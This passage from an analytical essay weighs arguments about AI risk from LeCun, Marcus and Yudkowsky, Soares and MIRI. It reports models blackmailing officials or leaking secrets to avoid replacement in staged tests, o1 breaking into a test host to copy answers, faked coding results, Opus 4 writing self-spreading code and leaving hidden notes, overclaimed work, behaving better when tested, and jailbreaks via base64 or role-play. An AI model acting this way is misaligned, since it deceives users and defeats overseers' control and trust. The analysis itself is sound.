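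A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It adds each token to the text so far, reads the text again, and chooses the next. The technical term for this is autoregressive. LeCun assumes that each new token has some small probability, *e*, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a token does no damage is then 1 − *e*. If errors are independent of one another, an answer of *n* tokens is correct only if all *n* tokens do no damage, so the probabilities multiply:

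P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.001, or one fatal token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) has a 37 percent chance of being correct. At 2,000 tokens the chance is 14 percent, and at 5,000 it is below 1 percent. If developers halve the error rate to 0.0005, the chance rises to 61 percent at 1,000 tokens and 37 percent at 2,000. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length a model can manage at the same level of success. A 99 percent chance of getting 1,000 tokens right would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

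In tweets about the slides, LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller but said it could not eliminate the problem (the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the tweets). A year later, in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote under the formula, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The Harvard slide that month gave the formula without mentioning the assumption. By September 2025 he had written the assumption next to the formula, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, but he still concluded that language models are doomed.

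Even with the assumption, the formula does not show that, because it sets no maximum length. If training cuts *e* to a tenth, the workable length grows tenfold, and it keeps growing as long as training keeps cutting *e*. The formula is therefore compatible with the several-hundredfold growth in time horizons since 2023. It does imply that for any fixed error rate, some answer is too long to get right. But using it to rule out a dangerous plan would require knowing both the plan's length and the current error rate. LeCun gives neither number in the slides, so the formula illustrates how errors could accumulate but does not estimate what models can do.

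### Errors that a system can repair

Brando Miranda of Stanford, in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), accepted that the formula is mathematically valid but listed three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. If any of these is false, the chance of success may fall much more slowly.

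The most important assumption is that errors are permanent. LeCun's slide shows all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. Once a model takes a wrong branch, it can't get back, because it can't erase a token. Whether that makes the answer wrong depends on whether "the answer" means the whole text or only the final result. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, checks the calculation, and then gives the corrected figure, 102. The text still contains the mistake, but the user gets the right number.

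An early debate about this took place on the forum LessWrong, under the 2023 post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. The post quotes a defense of LeCun by a user, Razied, who explained why a mistake might lead to more mistakes. A model learns from text that people wrote. If it is analyzing a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it has made a kind of mistake that chess books don't contain. It then continues as if the mistake were correct, which takes it further from anything in its training, until its moves become nonsense. Razied thought that to prevent this, developers would need more examples of the model's own mistakes followed by corrections than there is text on the internet.

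The post replied that a model might only need to learn to correct small errors before they grow. It also suggested that human language might contain enough of the structure of human thought for a model to learn general ways of recovering from errors. The post admitted that this was speculative. One commenter thought the matter was already settled, because models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes reached a wrong answer and then corrected it. If the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer, it does not simply accumulate.

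Another commenter restated the argument without assuming that errors are independent. The commenter compared how probable a model's passage and a typical human passage of the same length would be as human writing. The ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks in proportion to exp(−*nτ*), where *n* is the number of tokens and *τ* depends on how far the model's next-token choices differ from a human writer's and on how unpredictable each writer's choices are. The commenter argued that *τ* is always above zero because no model imitates people perfectly, so long outputs must end up far from the model's training text, where it has no examples to follow.

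This argument is better than the formula, but it relies on the wrong measure. A model can be correct even when it writes something that a person would have been unlikely to write. The post's author replied that each step has to make sense given the steps before it, but the whole sequence doesn't have to closely resemble one that a person produced. Razied repeated the chess test with GPT-4, which played legal and decent moves until about 30 moves into the game and then suggested three illegal ones. That was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, though GPT-4's play still broke down eventually. The commenter who had restated the argument wrote a little later that they had become less convinced that language models were doomed.

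A simple model shows how much repair changes. Suppose that at each step, an agent whose work is in order has a 1 percent chance of making an error. If its work already contains an error, it has a 20 percent chance of repairing it. Over a long run, the agent must enter the error state as often as it leaves it. If *w* is the share of the time it spends in error, then

0.01 × (1 − *w*) = 0.20 × *w*

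which gives *w* = 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5 percent. The table compares this agent with one that makes errors at the same rate but never repairs them.

| Steps | Chance that the work is in order, no repair | Chance that the work is in order, 20% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Without repair, the chance of success falls toward zero. With repair, it settles at about 95 percent within 20 steps or so and stays there however long the task. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate then cuts the share of time in error roughly by half at every task length. A developer can therefore make an agent much more dependable by improving its ability to find its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

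Miranda proposed testing which curve describes real systems by letting a model work with a checker such as Lean and measuring how success changes with length. He reported no results. If the curve with repair fits better, he argued, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker, and the formula gives no reason to abandon language models altogether.

Some errors do fit LeCun's assumption, however. An agent can rewrite a bad line of code, but it may not be able to restore a disk that it has erased. LeCun gave that example, which has happened, in an interview that the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in June 2026. Suppose a plan of 1,000 steps includes ten widely spaced ones that nobody can undo, and the plan fails if the agent's work contains an error when it reaches any of them. If the chance of an error is 5 percent each time, the plan succeeds about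 61 percent of the time. That is much lower than 95 percent but about 14,000 times as high as 0.004 percent. The calculation also assumes that every error has the same chance of repair. In practice a language model may never notice an error that comes from something it has misunderstood, and METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt suggests that such errors are common.

A plan that depends on secrecy is harder still, because the agent can repair its own work but can't make a witness forget a suspicious email. A skeptic could build a reasonable argument from weakness on steps like these, but would need more than the formula to show that a catastrophe requires many irreversible or conspicuous steps and that agents get them wrong too often.

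### Unfamiliar questions and the meaning of "redesign"

LeCun often presents the formula with another argument, which does not depend on the length of an answer. When Fridman asked whether the many true statements in a model's training text might draw it back toward the truth, LeCun answered that developers can train a model to respond well to perhaps 80 percent of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. He mentioned that people had broken models by adding a string of random characters to a question or translating a few of its words into another language.

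LeCun repeated the point to James Manyika, a Google executive, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that a system that had seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look stupid because nobody trained it on a particular version of a question. One of his examples in the June interview was a user who says the car wash is 100 meters away and asks whether to walk. Many models recommend walking because it's so close, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

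This objection is more serious than the formula, because a plan to cause a catastrophe would put an agent in situations that its developers never trained it for. Rabanser and colleagues found some support for it, since agents on open-ended tasks often did worse when someone reworded their instructions. But researchers have to measure how often models fail in unfamiliar situations, and that rate changes from one generation of models to the next.

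It has also become unclear which systems LeCun's criticism covers. He told Manyika that some systems now reason by producing many candidate answers and having another network pick the best. He called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems "are no longer pure LLMs." He also accepted that programs and mathematical proofs are special, because a computer can run or check them. If adding search, tools and a checker counts as the major redesign he asked for, companies have already begun it, and the formula applies to systems that few people now use for long tasks. Otherwise, systems without the redesign are doing work the formula seemed to rule out.

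### Uncontrollable but harmless: LeCun's position from 2023 to 2026

LeCun mostly agrees with people in AI safety about control. He told Fridman in 2024 that they were right that language models are not controllable, and he repeated this in the slides of September 2025. In June 2026, 鉅亨網 reported that he considered language models inherently unsafe and did not think they could become reliable and safe. He described the usual training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as soft constraints that developers add afterward. They make dangerous output less likely, but an input unlike anything in training can still trigger it.

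In October 2026, LeCun sounded much more relaxed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase describes his reaction to recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, which he blamed on poor oversight and system design. Eleven days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said present AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

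Most of this is consistent. *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets him as agreeing with many safety researchers that language models are uncontrollable, but thinking them too weak to be a threat. He thus accepts the conclusions of both the argument from weakness and the argument from poor control. His remark about fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the June interview. The two are consistent if he meant in Seoul that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer, and in June that it can't guarantee their absence. But he used the weaker claim to argue against slowing AI down, and the stronger one to argue that a different kind of system should decide what an AI does. Someone who heard only one of them would misunderstand his view.

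He calls this design objective-driven, and expects the powerful AI of the future to use it. Language models would still handle language and work such as coding and mathematics. The central part of the design is a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. The system generates several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that best meets its objectives. Some of these objectives are guardrails, fixed terms that rule out unsafe results. In his Harvard lecture, LeCun illustrated the planning with a trip from New York University to Paris. The highest level plans to get to the airport and onto a plane. A lower level works out how to reach the airport, and a level below that works out how to leave the building and hail a taxi. The guardrails apply at every level.

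Such a system would check a plan against its guardrails before acting, a real advantage over a language model, which has only learned a tendency to behave. LeCun acknowledges that developers could specify an objective badly and that the world model could predict wrongly, but he thinks they could find and fix such failures more easily than hallucinations. In an early result, a small world model with 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, succeeded in 96 percent of attempts at a simple control task, 鉅亨網 reported. Building an assistant that understands when its actions would harm someone is much harder. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the idea. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1.03 billion in 2026 to build systems based on world models, according to TechSpot.

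Building objectives into a system does not solve the problem of controlling it, and may make the problem worse. The boat-racing agent had an explicit objective, to collect points, and met it in a way its developers did not want. A guardrail against harming people works only if the system can recognize harm in a predicted future, and predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Errors can compound in a chain of predicted states much as they can in a chain of tokens. LeCun proposes predicting less detail at longer range, which may well help but does not eliminate compounding errors.

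LeCun told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety and that guardrails would sometimes fail. He expected developers to correct the failures, just as engineers spent decades making jet engines reliable, and thought it ridiculous to think that getting something slightly wrong would kill everyone. In his formula, he treats a language model's mistakes as permanent, yet here he expects people to be able to repair the mistakes of a much more powerful system. Both could be true, since engineers have more ways to correct a machine than a model has to correct a sentence. But in comparing AI to jet engines, he assumes that a faulty system will let engineers correct it, which is what his opponents mainly doubt.

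His reassurance about current systems therefore depends mostly on the weakness of language models, and he has had to narrow that claim. His March 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. By 2026 he was treating mathematics as an exception. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that language models work well in coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. In Seoul he again made an exception for mathematics and software when he said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know.

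The argument that AI is harmless is weaker for software, because an agent that can write and test code can also look for security flaws, even without understanding how a car gets to a car wash. LeCun may be right that language models will never manage the physical world well enough to threaten humanity. In June 2026 he told CNBC, according to TechSpot, that he did not expect generally reliable agents until they were based on world models. But if he is wrong about what language models can do, companies would have powerful systems of the kind he thinks nobody can make safe.

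## Gary Marcus: AI that is weak but widely used can still be dangerous

Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models are a poor route to powerful AI, but he finds this much less comforting. Since early 2023 he has argued that weak AI can do great harm if enough people rely on it and companies connect it to enough of the world. His argument still applies when the error rate falls, as long as people's use of AI grows faster than the error rate falls.

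### Mediocre AI

In March 2023 Marcus publicized the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, who had begun to say that AI might be a threat to humanity. Some readers wondered whether Marcus had changed his mind about language models, and he replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he hadn't. He still thought they had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and he didn't see machines that rapidly improve themselves as an immediate possibility. In the near term he worried about "mediocre AI", by which he meant unreliable systems like Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 with huge numbers of users and growing access to the outside world. One startup, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

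Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power is often a matter of access. A person of modest intelligence who held the nuclear codes could, in principle, destroy the world. The example is extreme, but it shows how an AI could cause a catastrophe without the long plan that the argument from weakness requires. A system that already controls something important can do damage with one wrong command. In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* (April 2023), Marcus objected to companies connecting a technology that was "fundamentally unreliable and not tightly controlled" to everything.

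*AI risk ≠ AGI risk* also warns of a second danger, that criminals and terrorists will use language models for fraud and propaganda. Marcus has discussed the two dangers together ever since. The harms he listed in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026) include fake pornography, phishing and surveillance. They support his view that AI needn't be brilliant to be dangerous, but most of them aren't errors, because the AI does what its user wants. A more accurate model writes a more convincing phishing email, so this kind of harm may well get worse as error rates fall.

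### Why Marcus signed the pause letter

The same month, Marcus signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They described a race to build digital minds "that no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control." They wanted companies to develop shared safety rules during the pause, have outside experts audit them, and redirect research toward making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

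The pause did not fit Marcus's argument well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it would not have affected the use of systems already on the market. If the danger comes from mediocre AI in wide use, halting the training of larger models would leave most of that danger in place.

Marcus did not help draft the letter, which he knew was a compromise. In *I am not afraid of robots* he wrote that he had never thought the moratorium had a realistic chance. He found the letter "too hypey" about AGI and doubted that anyone could say which systems were more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had not disclosed that model's size. He signed because he thought it was time for people to speak up together, and he strongly agreed with the passage on redirecting research.

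Marcus would have preferred the proposal he had written a month earlier with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. They wanted to temporarily ban wide deployment, but not research, until governments had a system like the one for approving medicines. Companies would release a model in stages and make a documented case that it was safe. This follows much more directly from his argument, because it limits how many people use a system before anyone has tested it.

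### From "overblown" fears to a recall

In June 2023 Marcus told the news agency AFP that fears of extinction might be "overblown" for now, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*. He had not signed the previous week's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He found the extinction scenarios too vague. He was more worried that companies were building systems without "very good control" over them, which posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential."

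Two years later, Marcus put more weight on control. In his June 2025 post *LLMs*, he called language models "dishonest, unpredictable, and potentially dangerous." He cited tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic had not seen this in real use. Marcus did not think the models had motives, but he thought they could still issue an instruction that would be deadly if a person or another program carried it out.

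He also wrote that models' failure to keep to their instructions "is not getting better." That now looks too strong, because Rabanser and colleagues found that rule-breaking had fallen, although their tests covered only ordinary customer service, while Anthropic had designed its tests to tempt the models. Marcus's argument about wide use doesn't depend on his claim about instructions.

At a conference in December 2025, Marcus said of language models, "You can't really align them," according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. His example was that models hallucinate even when people tell them not to. This is rather weak evidence about alignment, because a model that can't detect the gaps in its knowledge can't follow that instruction, however well its developers have aligned it. Developers can also succeed where an instruction alone fails, as OpenAI did when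 it got gpt-5-thinking-mini to guess less often.

By autumn 2026 Marcus could cite incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organizations' systems without permission. On September 26, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. On October 5 he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. On October 10, after Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, he repeated the demand in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He wrote that until companies could fix their agents, they should take them off the market, "just like a car with defective brakes."

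His opinion of language models barely changed over this period. In February 2026, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that models had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but denied that success on particular tasks amounts to general intelligence. They think general intelligence requires coping with unfamiliar situations. That November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus acknowledged "an argument that things are improving" but still called the systems poor at following instructions.

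Marcus changed his proposed remedy several times. In 2023 he joined a call to pause training, though he preferred to limit deployment. In June 2025 he saw "zero chance" of slowing the AI race and hoped for new kinds of systems that would follow human instructions better. In 2026 he wanted the government to remove a whole class of products from sale.

The recall is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2025. A carmaker recalls a car because it knows how to repair the brakes. If nobody can align a language model, a recall of agents "until they can be fixed" would last until companies replaced language models altogether, which could take many years. The two positions are compatible if "fixed" means something less than aligned. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus asked for industry standards that would require companies to monitor their agents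 and run them in good sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from the internet. A company can contain an agent it can't align, so a recall that lasted only until agents were contained could be short.

### Fewer errors per action, more errors in total

Marcus made the central claim in 2024 and quoted it again in September 2026: "The more people use LLMs, the more trouble we are going to be in." He gave no figures, but this could be true even while models improve. As a hypothetical example, if the error rate fell to a tenth between those dates while the number of actions people hand over to AI grew a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many errors.

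| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 million | 100 million |
| Share that are wrong | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of errors that people catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 10,000 | 300,000 |

The model's error rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but the total number of errors has risen tenfold. Uncaught errors have risen thirtyfold because people also check less carefully. They have some reason to, since someone who used to find a mistake in every twentieth result, and kept checking, will probably start to skim when it's only one in every two hundred.

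Reliability also affects how much people use an AI system. Marcus's example is AutoGPT, an early agent program that he warned the US Senate about in May 2023. It got stuck in loops, hallucinated and cost a lot to run, so people soon lost patience with it. He wrote in UnHerd that it fell out of use before it could cause too much chaos. Its errors protected people, because nobody would give important work to such a bad product. People would give a better agent more work and more passwords, so a fall in the error rate can increase use by enough to outweigh the improvement.

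AI can become a better tradeoff for users even as its total number of errors grows. In the example, correct actions rise from 950,000 to 99.5 million, and users get 199 correct results for every error instead of 19. Most people would accept that trade if the mistakes were small, such as a wrong restaurant booking. The total matters more when a single error could be a disaster. Suppose each action at first has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1 percent. If the risk per action then falls to one in ten billion but the number of actions grows to 100 million, the chance rises to 1 percent.

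The argument fails if severe errors become rarer faster than use grows. Suppose one in 1,000 of the uncaught errors in the table does serious harm. That would mean ten serious accidents at the earlier date and 300 at the later one. But if developers concentrated on the worst failures and cut the share to one in 100,000 by the later date, there would be only three, even though total errors had risen tenfold. Commercial aviation similarly carries many more passengers than in the 1970s, with fewer deaths. Nobody has published a comparable count for AI. The share of wrong answers on a factual test is a poor measure of serious harm, because a wrong date and a deleted database each count as one error.

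It also fails if companies or governments restrict what AI can reach. An agent that can only draft an email for a person to send can make the same mistakes as one that sends email itself, but with much less effect. Some companies have begun to restrict access. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet, and Anthropic has ended live access in its internal tests. But OpenAI's change doesn't stop customers from using its models to browse the web. Marcus is mostly worried about widely used products, so these measures don't yet meet his objection.

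### Weapons and infrastructure

M.L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about a case where what AI can access matters more than how many people use it. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings proposes that governments and other organizations ban generative AI, which includes language models, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate.

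Cummings's main evidence comes from self-driving cars, which use other kinds of AI but have a similar problem. Some of them brake hard for objects that don't exist, and the car behind runs into them. In US accident data, these false detections caused about twice as many crashes as failures to detect a real object did. Self-driving services employ remote staff who step in when a car gets confused. She doubts this would work for weapons, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure, when checking matters most, tend to stop questioning the machine. This is called automation bias.

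She would lift the ban if errors were predictable, which is different from being rare. If engineers knew that a car detected phantom objects in tunnels because of shadows, they could brighten its headlights there. They can't prepare for an error that could happen anywhere, even if it is rare. Much of her evidence that language models reason badly concerns GPT-4 and is out of date. One study she cites found that GPT-4 made successful plans in only about 12 percent of attempts. Predictability has improved less, at least on the open-ended tasks that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

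Cummings acknowledges that engineers discovered how common phantom braking was only by putting cars on real roads, so a ban could delay the discovery of faults. She suggests physical test ranges as a substitute. Her condition may also be too strict. Soldiers misidentify targets too, and nobody can predict exactly when. If an AI system misidentified targets much less often than soldiers do, a ban might lead to more deaths, although a single software fault could repeat across every weapon that used the software.

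Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 essay by a former head of industrial research, makes Marcus's point about infrastructure. He expects AI to end in disappointment, and he worries less about the smartest systems than about "incomplete intelligences" that pursue narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure. He also expects companies to lay off workers before AI can do their jobs, because executives mistake fluent language for dependable work. He thinks the political turning point may resemble WannaCry, a malicious program that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry is a good example of Marcus's argument because it had no intelligence and did its damage by reaching so many machines.

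### Is this only an argument for product safety?

A critic could accept everything so far and conclude that AI needs only ordinary safety rules. Cars and medicines also injure people through rare faults and wide use, and governments deal with them through testing, recalls and lawsuits, without treating them as threats to human survival. Marcus's comparisons support this reading. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he asked for the kind of careful thought that societies had given to medicine, aviation and cars.

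In March 2023, Marcus answered the objection by arguing that ranking risks is beside the point, because doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. That is a good reason to work on the harms of mediocre AI, but it doesn't connect them to extinction. He told AFP about a possible connection in June 2023. People might use AI to manipulate financial markets, the victims might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate to nuclear war. Weak AI could play a part in such a disaster, but so could a forged document, and most of the risk would come from how governments reacted. Even then, Marcus did not predict extinction, saying "I don't know."

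The journalist Casey Newton had contrasted people who call AI fake with people who see that it is dangerous. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called this a false choice because even a stupid AI can spread propaganda or help aim a weapon. He added that he would bet a lot on language models' progress slowing, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it." He argued that even a 5 percent chance of being wrong would justify preparing now, especially since a global treaty might take a decade. This is a sound reason for caution about powerful AI, but it comes from uncertainty about the future and would hold even if present models made no errors.

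Marcus relies more on errors when he argues that language models are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, an idea he put forward in 2023 and repeated in 2025. He argues that if companies can't control mediocre systems, they are in no position to control better ones. But he also expects AGI to need new ideas, and in June 2025 he hoped that alternatives to language models would be easier to instruct. If he is right, the faults of language models may show very little about how hard later systems will be to control.

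The rehearsal is more informative about companies and governments. Marcus thinks companies went ahead with agents despite his warnings because agents use far more computation than chatbots and so bring in more revenue. Companies would have the same motive to release a more powerful system early, whatever its design. As with Bing, this is better evidence that companies will sell AI before they can control it than that AI can't be controlled.

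## Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI: errors as a sign that developers cannot choose what AI does

Marcus uses language models' errors mainly to argue for keeping the models away from anything important. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, long before ChatGPT. They argue that present training methods don't let developers choose what an AI will aim at, and that a powerful enough AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone. When a model invents a court case, they see a small, early example of a model doing something its makers did not choose.

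### ChatGPT and the rules OpenAI could not enforce

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made an early popular version of the argument. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he collected tricks that users had found for getting around its rules. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the user wrote the request in base 64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. If a user asked it to play Yudkowsky, it would explain in his voice why it was wrong to do something, and then do it anyway.

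OpenAI had tried hard to prevent these failures with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best method it had. Alexander said that, whether or not readers cared about offensive chatbots, the failures showed that a leading company couldn't make its AI behave as it wanted.

Alexander also used a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to estimate how slowly such training might work. Redwood had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and penalize about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. At that pace, 60,000 examples would cut failures to about a thousandth of the original rate, but no number of examples would reach zero. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that writes stories, but not for a system where a single failure would be a disaster.

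Fixing one fault could also cause another. Alexander supposed that OpenAI's raters wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive. When ChatGPT didn't know something, it invented an answer because that seemed more helpful than giving none. If raters then punished false answers, he thought, the model might become more offensive, and correcting that could make it fall short on one of the other goals again.

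Alexander still expected the visible faults to fade. He wrote, "I regret to say that OpenAI will probably solve its immediate PR problem," because users were supplying thousands of examples for it to train against. He thought chatbots might end up about as secure as ordinary computers, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break into while everyone else uses them as intended. But he expected this kind of training to fail for an AI that could do terrible damage with one mistake, or one clever enough to behave well only while people were watching. He made this forecast before errors became rarer, so critics can't fairly call it an excuse invented afterward.

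### Why training rewards an invented precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument from weakness on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the reader question "Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?" (2025) by saying that hallucinations reveal "both a limitation and a misalignment."

Their example is a model that drafts a legal brief. Lawyers almost never write in a brief that they don't know the relevant case law. A paragraph with an invented case differs from a real one only in a few names and numbers, while a paragraph that admits ignorance looks much less like the briefs in the training text. So training strengthens whatever inside the model produces the confident invention, even though the user would prefer the admission.

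The same account explains why telling the model to say "I don't know" may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the model then does something like playing a lawyer who would admit ignorance if necessary. But that lawyer knows the precedents, so it is never necessary, and the model keeps citing cases that don't exist.

Developers also train models in other ways, which could in theory remove the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in mid-2025 that in practice, training for user satisfaction had taught models to flatter people, and the models still hallucinated. This was too pessimistic, since OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, released that August, bluffed far less than an earlier small model.

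Their explanation of where hallucinations come from is more convincing than their description of them as misalignment. In the main text they contrast what AIs "actually try to do", such as sound like a confident lawyer, with what users want. They largely withdraw this claim in a footnote, where they write that the model may have a motive to imitate people, sixteen motives that add up to something similar, or machinery that nobody should call a motive at all. That leaves the claim that training produced a tendency nobody intended, which is well supported but doesn't show that the model is aiming at something other than what users want. The case for calling a model misaligned is stronger if it detects a gap in its knowledge and bluffs than if it fails at the user's task because it can't detect the gap. Testers could check for bluffing by asking the model separately how likely it is that a legal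 case it cited exists. If it gives a low figure for a case it has just cited with confidence, a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the citation.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with skeptics that hallucinations limit what models can do. They call unreliability a big hindrance to major scientific work, because a project like building a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors. But they add that unreliability could either hold AI back for years or be the last obstacle, in which case one clever fix would carry AI past a critical threshold. They don't claim to know which. Many people are working on the problem because a solution would be lucrative, and that could mean either that a fix is near or that the problem is unusually hard.

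A single fix could have that effect, but since 2023 agents' time horizons have doubled repeatedly, and no single technique has suddenly made models dependable.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it makes little difference to their argument when AI becomes more reliable, because somebody will eventually make it so, either by adjusting language models or by replacing them. But if their conclusion holds however long hallucinations last, hallucinations can't be much of a reason to believe it. At most, they illustrate how training can produce behavior that nobody asked for.

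### The exhibits in MIRI's 2026 memo

A year later, in 2026, MIRI's short memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collected what MIRI considered early signs that the technology is very difficult to control, and invented facts were no longer among them.

| Exhibit | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated | Public use |
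| Users get every model to break its rules with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks | Public use |
| Chatbots feed users' delusions, tell them to stop taking medication or encourage suicide | Public use |
| Models blackmail officials and leak secrets to avoid replacement, and most of them take actions that would kill a person | Staged tests |
| OpenAI's o1, in a hacking test with a broken target, breaks into the program running the test and copies the answer | Test of hacking skill |
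| Claude 3.7 Sonnet fakes results on hard coding problems | Tests and public use |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 forges legal documents, tries to write self-spreading programs and leaves hidden notes for later copies of itself | Tests before release |
| Models oversell sloppy work and stop early while claiming to have finished, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed | Everyday use |
| Models detect that they are in a test and behave better | Tests |

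The list still includes false statements, but they are about the model's own work or goals, or they tell users what they seem to want to hear. None is a simple invented fact, such as a nonexistent precedent.

Hallucination was already a minor part of Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence in 2025, so the timing doesn't suggest that MIRI retreated from it because models had improved. That year, on another page of the book's website, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they listed six cases as their main evidence that AIs have strange drives: Claude Opus 4's scheming, models' willingness to kill in a staged test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating, Grok's antisemitism, ChatGPT's flattery after an update, and users' delusions. Hallucination appeared only further down, among general oddities, such as a model that mentioned a vacation with its ex-wife. Yudkowsky and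 Soares discussed hallucination at length elsewhere because skeptics had raised it.

The memo's exhibits are also better evidence. A wrong date could be due to a lack of skill, but o1 needed more skill to break into the host program than to report that the target was down. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about delusions. If asked in the abstract, a chatbot will say that it is harmful to encourage a psychotic person's beliefs. Hours into a conversation with such a person, it may encourage those beliefs anyway. The model has the relevant knowledge, and its developers didn't want this behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the model might fail to use the knowledge in a long conversation, which would make the behavior closer to a mistake.

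In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, objected that every item on the 2025 list was recognizably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They thought the list therefore supported a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it matters less for control, because neither xAI nor Anthropic chose these behaviors.

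Their other objection, that the behaviors are rare, is more important. More than a billion people use AI, so anyone can fill a list with appalling cases even if the rate of such cases is tiny and falling. The memo's most useful figure is an estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day have the potential for severe distortion of reality. That is a large count, but only a rate could show whether developers are getting better or worse at preventing such conversations.

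Some of these examples have become outdated, as the invented court cases did. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96 percent of runs in one staged test, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that set of tests. If the frequency of blackmail and hallucinations was evidence of poor control, MIRI has to explain what their disappearance is evidence of.

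### A probability test

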